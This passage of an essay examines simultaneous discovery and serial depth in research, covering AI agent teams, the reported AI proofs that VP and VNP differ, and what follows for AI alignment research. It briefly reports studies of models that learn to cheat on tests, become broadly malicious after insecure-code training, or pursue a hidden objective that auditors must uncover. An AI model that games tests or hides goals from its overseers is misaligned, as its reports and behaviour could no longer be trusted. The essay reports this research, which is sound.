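Other results vary with the task. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks and raised the average best score on one of them by 21 per cent. The extra agents brought no gain on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, which resembles Trammell's NanoGPT problem in that it involves training a small language model. *AutoScientists* (2026) also found that the best team size differed between tasks. The reasons it lists include how far a task can be divided and how many distinct directions are worth trying.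 In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tested ideas on its own robot and copied the others' successful ideas. Adding agents and robots sharply cut the time needed to find a reliable method.

Such results may not hold for much larger teams. *AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for how performance depends on the number of agents and the time they have. By construction, performance in this formula approaches perfection as the number of agents grows without limit, however short the time. Trammell disputes that assumption, and a good fit to data from small teams would not show that it is true.

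The largest teams have also worked without a comparison group. OpenAI used a group of about ten thousand agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so there is no way to tell how much the additional agents contributed.

### Two proofs that VP and VNP differ

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported on 3 December that Anthropic and OpenAI had published solutions to the same 47-year-old problem within hours of each other in November 2026, with Anthropic first.

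The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products. The determinant has a shortcut that lets a computer calculate it quickly even for a big table, but nobody had found one for the permanent.

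In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists. He defined a class of formulas, now called VP, that a computer can evaluate using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size, n. Another class, VNP, includes all of VP and certain sums of exponentially many such formulas. The permanent belongs to VNP, so if it is not in VP, the two classes differ.

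Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that no fixed power of n is enough operations. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives their results. Anthropic showed that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), where c is some positive constant, and OpenAI showed the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power nᵈ, because nᵈ equals 2 to the power d log n, and (log n)^(4/3) and (log n)^(5/4) both eventually exceed any fixed multiple of log n.

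AI did nearly all the work. An internal research version of Anthropic's Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI credited its 30-page paper to an unnamed internal model.

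The two publications were 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), but the gap between the discoveries was probably different. OpenAI says it had its result on 6 November, 17 days before either company published, though it has released no evidence of this. Anthropic's discovery date is unknown. OpenAI may well have published when it did because Anthropic had just published, much as Correns published after seeing de Vries's paper on heredity.

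It is very unlikely that OpenAI derived its proof from Anthropic's paper. Its model would have had to read the paper, find a different bound, and write 440,000 lines of Lean in under four hours. Influence in the other direction is harder to rule out completely, because Anthropic's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript among its hundred or more references. 新智元 doesn't identify the manuscript, which could easily be about something else. Miho's article on the Czech site Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, describes the proofs as independently worked out, and nothing public contradicts this.

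Rumours can also link two efforts without passing on any mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes on 1 September, after its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI says that it saw none of the other team's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. The proofs can therefore be independent in content but not in timing. News of a discovery usually makes rivals stop work, but here a report without details prompted OpenAI to begin. Nobody has reported anything similar about VP and VNP.

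Aaronson, a complexity theorist, thought on a first reading that the two proofs used similar techniques. Both compress a calculation and then use diagonalization, a nineteenth-century method of constructing something different from every item on a list. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs share some ideas but differ in some key steps. Their different bounds suggest that neither is a copy of the other. But the two AI models were presumably trained on much the same mathematical literature, so their discoveries may have been less independent than those of Newton and Leibniz.

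It isn't clear that any new mathematics made the proof possible. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases, and handles one of them by diagonalization. Strassen's theory dates from the 1980s. Researchers in a programme called geometric complexity theory had worked directly on the permanent and the determinant since 2001, but according to Aaronson neither proof uses it. So 25 years of work that looked like a prerequisite apparently wasn't one. Some of the recent papers Anthropic cites may have been prerequisites, but specialists will need some time to find out.

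The number and ability of the researchers had certainly changed. If the field had been on course to produce one proof every 47 years, the chance of a second within a month of the first would have been about 0.2 per cent. The case therefore resembles the telephone, where a sudden increase in effort ended a long search with nearly simultaneous results. Neither company has disclosed how long its model ran or how many copies it used, so we can't use the case to work out how much each additional AI researcher contributed.

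The proofs may eventually provide a test of a prerequisite chain. According to Quanta Magazine, many experts saw the VP versus VNP problem as a prerequisite for the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Fortnow is doubtful, because ordinary computation may be much more powerful than the additions and multiplications in Valiant's classes, and the new result supplies no technique for dealing with it. If someone settles P versus NP without drawing on either proof, the experts will have been wrong that it depended on VP versus VNP, even though they correctly judged VP versus VNP to be easier.

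## What the argument suggests for AI alignment research

AI alignment research is the attempt to make advanced AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. It ranges from experiments on existing models to theoretical work on what it means for a machine to have a goal.

Alignment researchers don't control when powerful AI arrives, so it matters whether their field is short of people or of years.

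### Serial depth and tasks that nobody can split

In 2014, Ord weighed serial depth, a reason to start some research early, against what he called nearsightedness, a reason to wait. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may discover that it addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He wanted early effort to go mostly into choosing a direction and building the field, since an hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work.

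Ord assumed there was a lot of time. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050. If there is much less time, waiting for a clearer view makes less sense, but a long series of steps may not fit into the remaining years even if work starts immediately.

Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, gave a numerical example of the problem in 2022. In his example, aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, which 180 people could complete in five years. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them faster. If advanced AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Work that brought AI two years closer would then be fatal,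 even if it also completed all 900 of the divisible person-years.

The four long pieces don't depend on one another, though, so four people could work on them at the same time and finish in 25 years. If each piece needed the one before it, the work would take a century. Soares's example is therefore about long indivisible tasks, not a chain of prerequisites. In the model of steps and search time, it greatly lengthens the irreducible time of a step without adding any steps. Multiples are at best evidence about chains. Even if two groups had independently made each discovery in alignment, that wouldn't show that any piece of the work takes 25 years.

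Soares's historical examples are closer to the singletons Wentworth asked for, discoveries with no near rival, than to multiples. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without withdrawing for several years to rework the basic concepts. General relativity took Einstein about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, which supports the idea of a long task that can't be divided, but not one that takes 25 years.

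Soares also describes a process that really is a chain. A field first forms around slightly wrong concepts. Its students learn enough from these to understand the problem and are young enough to see it differently, so they replace the concepts with better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, a rush of people in the last five years won't be enough. He considers even 25 years fast for this.

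Quantum mechanics fits his description well. Planck found his radiation formula in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg, who was born the next year, published the first full version of the theory in 1925. Calculus fits less well, because Leibniz was already an adult when he began learning mathematics seriously in 1673, and he had the essentials within three years. A field may need newcomers without having to wait for them to grow up. If so, part of the generation-long delay that looks irreducible is search time, which recruiting from other fields could shorten.

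Soares thinks only some alignment work has to be done serially. He expects that many people could divide up the study of an existing AI's behaviour and internal workings. He thinks the serial part is mostly theory, such as understanding what optimization is or finding the right concepts for thinking about minds.

### Whether alignment researchers build on one another

In 2023 Soares added that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers don't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He named five people with their own research programmes, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, and said that none of them much sped up the others. Each capable newcomer tends to start a new direction. Assistants and organisers might double a leader's speed, but Soares had tried several ways to get multiple leaders to pursue one direction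 together, and all had failed.

He illustrated this with what he called a crappy toy model, in which every leader's approach succeeds after exactly 30 years. So the field needs 30 years from the day the first leader starts, no matter how many others join.

The result depends on everyone taking exactly the same time. Suppose instead that each approach takes 30 years on average but has the same chance of succeeding in any year. The first of five leaders working separately would then succeed after an average of six years. If half of the 30 years is irreducible and half is search, one leader still takes 30 years on average, but the first of five succeeds after 18 and the first of ten after 16.5. Soares accepts that paths differ in length and that extra people help somewhat. The disagreement is over how much of each path is irreducible, which nobody has measured.

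If many approaches lead nowhere, new leaders also raise the chance that somebody is on a workable one.

If Soares's description of alignment theory in 2023 is right, we would expect the field to produce mostly singletons. Multiples are most likely when several people attack the same problem with the same tools, and he describes people pursuing different problems with different intuitions. In the model, few multiples imply long searches, which extra people can shorten. So anyone who accepts Soares's account can't also use multiples to argue that the field needs more time rather than more people.

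His account is also hard to reconcile with a prerequisite chain across the whole field, because in a chain later researchers have to use what earlier ones found. There may still be a chain within each programme. The field would then be a set of long parallel chains, and a newcomer could start another but couldn't do much to speed up the existing ones.

Some readers of Soares's post thought the cause was partly cultural. Academic journals make researchers build on existing work, whereas people who publish on forums can reinvent an idea in their own terms and get credit for it. If this is common, alignment should have many rediscoveries, which would suggest that people weren't reading one another rather than that prerequisites had just become available.

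### Whether safety work is harder to divide

Serial depth matters most if making AI safe requires more of it than making AI powerful. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that it does. FAI stands for friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people. He expected friendly AI to need insights that depend on earlier insights, while developers could cobble together unfriendly AI by dividing up the work and using more computing power. He therefore thought faster economic growth would help unfriendly AI more, and he would have preferred slower growth.

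Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, replied in the same discussion that the argument needed five things to be true:

1. Whether AI is friendly matters more than anything else for the future.
2. AI will arrive quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
3. The outcome depends mainly on having the right theory of how an AI keeps its goals stable.
4. Compared with work on unfriendly AI, the main difficulty in developing that theory is its serial depth.
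5. A 1 per cent boost to the economy this year would noticeably change how far researchers divide up AI work.

He wouldn't give any of these more than an even chance, and he put the chance of all five below 1 per cent. If the five claims were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all five being true would be about 3 per cent.

Yudkowsky objected that almost anything looks improbable if you break it into enough conditions. He thought the second condition was irrelevant and that the third and fourth were really one. He put the odds in favour of the first condition at between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, the combined one at between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the last at 10 to 1 or better. If we take the last as exactly 10 to 1, convert the odds to probabilities and multiply them, the whole argument has a roughly 50 to 66 per cent chance of holding. His estimate and Christiano's differed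 by a factor of more than fifty, though they worked from nearly the same list.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had data on the fourth condition, which concerns serial depth. Yudkowsky found it easier to argue that safety work divides up less well than other AI work than to argue the opposite. Christiano thought many other pictures of the problem were possible, including some in which more parallel work would help safety. He compared the problem to building a dam that is safe only if its builders understand it well. He thought it would be odd to conclude that hiring more people makes the dam less safe because one of them might stumble on a way to build it without understanding it.

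*Economic growth and parallelization of work* raises a more basic objection to Yudkowsky. If the economy grows but the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher who no longer has to drive to work has more hours to think, and can do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people. Growth would then favour work that is hard to divide. This is a good point about tasks that consist of one person's labour, but it doesn't apply to time spent waiting for an experiment to finish. And if growth also brings powerful AI closer, researchers may lose more time than they gain.

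Researchers also disagree about which prerequisites alignment has. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that it is hard to work productively on more challenging alignment problems before implementing basic solutions. One basic solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. If the harder problems do depend on implementing such methods, alignment has a prerequisite chain that includes working AI systems. Starting on the later problems 20 years early would then achieve little, because the systems they depend on wouldn't exist yet.

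Soares has heard a stronger version of this from people who build more capable AI. They say that nobody can properly study alignment without an artificial mind to examine, and that many more researchers will take up the subject once there is one. He replies that there won't be much time by then, partly because of simultaneous discovery. If one laboratory is close to building a dangerous system, others probably are too, and they won't all wait.

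### Adding people to a small field

In the simple model, adding researchers saves the most time when a field has few of them. In 2022 about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from perhaps five a decade earlier. If a discovery would take 150 people 30 years, another 150 would save 15 years. If the field already had 1,500 people, the discovery would take three years, and another 150 would save only about three months.

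Supporters of rapid growth also argue that newcomers bring new research directions. Others in the field have disputed this from experience, reporting that established researchers were busy looking after newcomers and that their surroundings had become less stimulating. They also saw many new groups but almost no new agendas, and most existing agendas were at least five years old. Large communities tend to reward agreement, and it is hard to tell whether a new alignment researcher is making progress.

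In the model's terms, these critics claim that each researcher's chance of making a discovery falls as the number of researchers rises. If doubling the field halves that chance, the search takes as long as before. They may be right about how the field was growing, but a falling chance of discovery is different from serial depth. Better mentoring or better tests of progress could remove the problem, much as Trammell's "parallelization technology" would, but they could not remove a necessary step from a chain.

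It is also hard to reconcile with Soares's complaint that each newcomer goes off in a new direction. The field has too little variety if newcomers mostly join old agendas, and too little cooperation if they mostly start their own. But both could be true, because Soares was describing the few people able to lead research and the critics were describing everybody else.

### Whether restraint achieves anything

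People also use multiples to argue against slowing down particular technologies. "Differential technological development" means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, for example by working on alignment while holding back on making AI more capable. If every discovery arrives when its prerequisites do, this can't work. More money wouldn't make a protective technology arrive sooner, and if one group held back from building a dangerous one, somebody else would build it.

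Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make this case for AI that can replace human workers. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Besides the telephone, they cite the process for smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered separately in 1886, and the jet engine, which Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each got running in 1937. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed irrigation, street grids and bureaucracies without contact. They estimate that the computing power for training a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained it. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers may delay but won't stop.

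A few famous pairs of simultaneous discoveries are weak evidence for such a general claim. Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about which technologies eventually arrive, they accept that people can delay a technology, and for alignment research the delay may be what matters. In Soares's example, a difference of two years determines whether the long tasks are finished.

How much one group can delay a discovery depends on how many others are close to it. Suppose each of five laboratories would take ten years on average to make a discovery alone. The first to succeed will then take two years on average. If one laboratory drops out, the average rises to two and a half. If there were only two laboratories, one dropping out would raise it from five years to ten. If all five agreed to halve their efforts, it would rise from two years to four. So in a crowded race, restraint by one group causes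 little delay, but an agreement among all of them causes much more. The historical multiples are weak evidence about such agreements, because the people involved were competing or didn't know about each other.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes a common excuse for work that makes AI more capable, that others would soon do the same thing. The excuse is better for popular approaches, because important and obvious problems attract more rivals, and one more researcher may bring a result forward by only a few months. Soares makes the same distinction, and adds that an unusual idea is less likely to speed up AI but could do so by years if it works. Even small accelerations can add up to a large one if a thousand researchers each decide that their own contribution makes little difference.

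In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago argues against the claim that technologies have a fixed order. His company, Workshop Labs, is building AI meant to assist people rather than replace them. Drago observes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and he argues that governments made renewable energy competitive by subsidising it years before it could pay for itself. He also finds the determinists' claim hard to test. Barnett and colleagues first say that inventions follow quickly once they are possible, but when they discuss nuclear power and human cloning, they limit the claim to technologies that offer a large and quick advantage.

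People do not always adopt a technology soon after it becomes possible, as the wheel shows. Renewable energy is more directly relevant to AI because it suggests that deliberate effort can change when a technology becomes practical. The telephone suggests the same, since it was developed quickly once telegraph research became lucrative. If money can make inventions arrive sooner, sponsors can choose which ones to speed up.

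Drago also says that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. A prerequisite chain fixes the order of the discoveries along it, but two discoveries on separate branches can come in either order. Differential development is therefore possible wherever the protective technology doesn't depend on the dangerous one. Christiano and Soares disagree about whether alignment is such a case. The dangerous technology has to come first if researchers can study alignment only in highly capable systems, but not if they can do much of the theory without such systems.

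In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that complete determinism leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. He grants that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent yet. We can only guess whether it will become one, but we can't rule it out from a list of past inventions.

### Independent discoveries in alignment

It would help to know how often alignment researchers make the same discovery independently, but nobody seems to have counted. *Is machine learning in a period of multiple discovery?* reports an impression that many people in machine learning were having very similar ideas. It looks for support in Wikipedia's list of multiple discoveries, finds only that their number rises with population, and calls the result inconclusive.

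Some cases are documented, though. The clearest is a technique called inoculation prompting, published in October 2025. A model trained on code that cheats to pass tests learns to cheat. Two groups, one including Daniel Tan and the other Nevan Wichers, found that they could largely prevent this by adding an instruction to the training examples that asks for cheating. The model then tends to learn to cheat when told to, and behaves better once the instruction is removed. The groups discovered each other too late to merge their projects, so they agreed on a common name and released their papers together. As with Bell and Gray, the matching dates are weak evidence of simultaneous discovery, but the two groups did develop the same technique separately.

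Both groups could draw on the same recent result. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues had shown that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The two papers came about eight months later.

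Emergent misalignment led to another near-coincidence in June 2025. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a single direction in a model's internal activity that they could remove to suppress the bad behaviour, and removing it also worked on models trained with different data. Within about a week, OpenAI published a study of its own models that traced the effect to a few internal features, the most important of which resembled a toxic character. OpenAI could hardly have done its study in a week. The two teams used different methods and didn't find exactly the same thing, but either result would have been a good start for someone who wanted to detect or reverse emergent misalignment.

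In an older case, from 2023, Hoagy Cunningham's team and a team at Anthropic each used sparse autoencoders to split a language model's activity into parts that people can interpret, and they published within three weeks of each other. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each pattern of activity using only a few items from a large dictionary. The two teams had read much of the same earlier work, including a public report from December 2022 that tried the method on artificial data.

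Anthropic also deliberately created something close to a multiple. In an exercise described in March 2025, it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. As with Herbert Simon's lunchtime puzzle, the organisers had already chosen a question that had an answer.

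These cases suggest that once a striking finding points experimental alignment researchers toward a result, several groups can be within months of reaching it. One more team would have brought inoculation prompting forward only slightly. The cases also suggest that the steps are short, since the field took eight months, not 25 years, to go from a clue to a tested technique. But we can't infer from a handful of known successes how common multiples are in the field, or whether small steps like these will add up to a solution.

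Conceptual work, where Soares expects the long serial tasks to be, has fewer clear examples. One candidate is the theory of how minds form concepts. Wentworth has tried to state when two different minds should explain what they observe with the same hidden variables. Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation", which became public in 2025, has similar aims and methods. The theories differ, and both men belong to a small community whose members know each other's work, so this is at most a partial and not fully independent multiple. If clear cases in conceptual work are as rare as they seem, one explanation is that few people are close to any given idea. Another is that researchers can't easily tell when two ideas expressed in different terms are the same, as happened with the conservation of energy.

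### AI systems as alignment researchers

All these estimates assume that humans do the research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes first building AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. He considers this easier than having people work out how to align a superintelligence directly, and he thinks how long people would need on their own is the wrong question. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, he expects disaster unless developers hold back a great deal.

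AI could shorten a step in two ways. Running many copies adds researchers, which reduces search time. An AI that is as good as a human researcher but thinks faster can also reduce irreducible time, if that time consists of one researcher's thinking. But faster thinking wouldn't shorten a training run, or the time people need to decide whether they trust a result. Suppose a step takes three years of search, one of thinking and one of human judgement. Making the search and the thinking ten times as fast would cut the total from five years to 1.4, and more than two thirds of the remaining time would be judgement.

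The experimental evidence so far is mostly about search. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI agent found the hidden objective in its test model about 13 per cent of the time. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42 per cent. About four fully independent attempts would have the same 42 per cent chance of at least one success, so running more copies helped, but with diminishing returns.

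In April 2026 Anthropic reported a larger experiment on how a weak model can teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The score measured how much of the strong model's potential advantage over its teacher the teaching recovered. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97 per cent in five more days, after about 800 hours of combined work. The copies did better when each began from a different suggestion, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas. However, the best method brought no significant improvement when the researchers tried it in training a full-scale Claude model.

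This greatly reduced search time on a problem where results could be scored automatically. Carlsmith expects AI to take over that kind of work first, along with ordinary experimental science and anything that formal methods can check. He is less confident about conceptual alignment research, because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and they already disagree about which existing work is good. He hopes that automated experimental research will produce better ways to evaluate conceptual research, for instance by detecting when an AI is deceiving its supervisors.

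If that works, AI could shorten even the tasks Soares considers indivisible. If it doesn't, AI systems may produce candidate theories far faster than people can judge them, and judging will cause most of the remaining delay. The machine-checked proof that VP and VNP differ avoided this problem because Valiant had stated in 1979 exactly what needed proving. Much of alignment theory still lacks an equivalent statement that researchers agree on.
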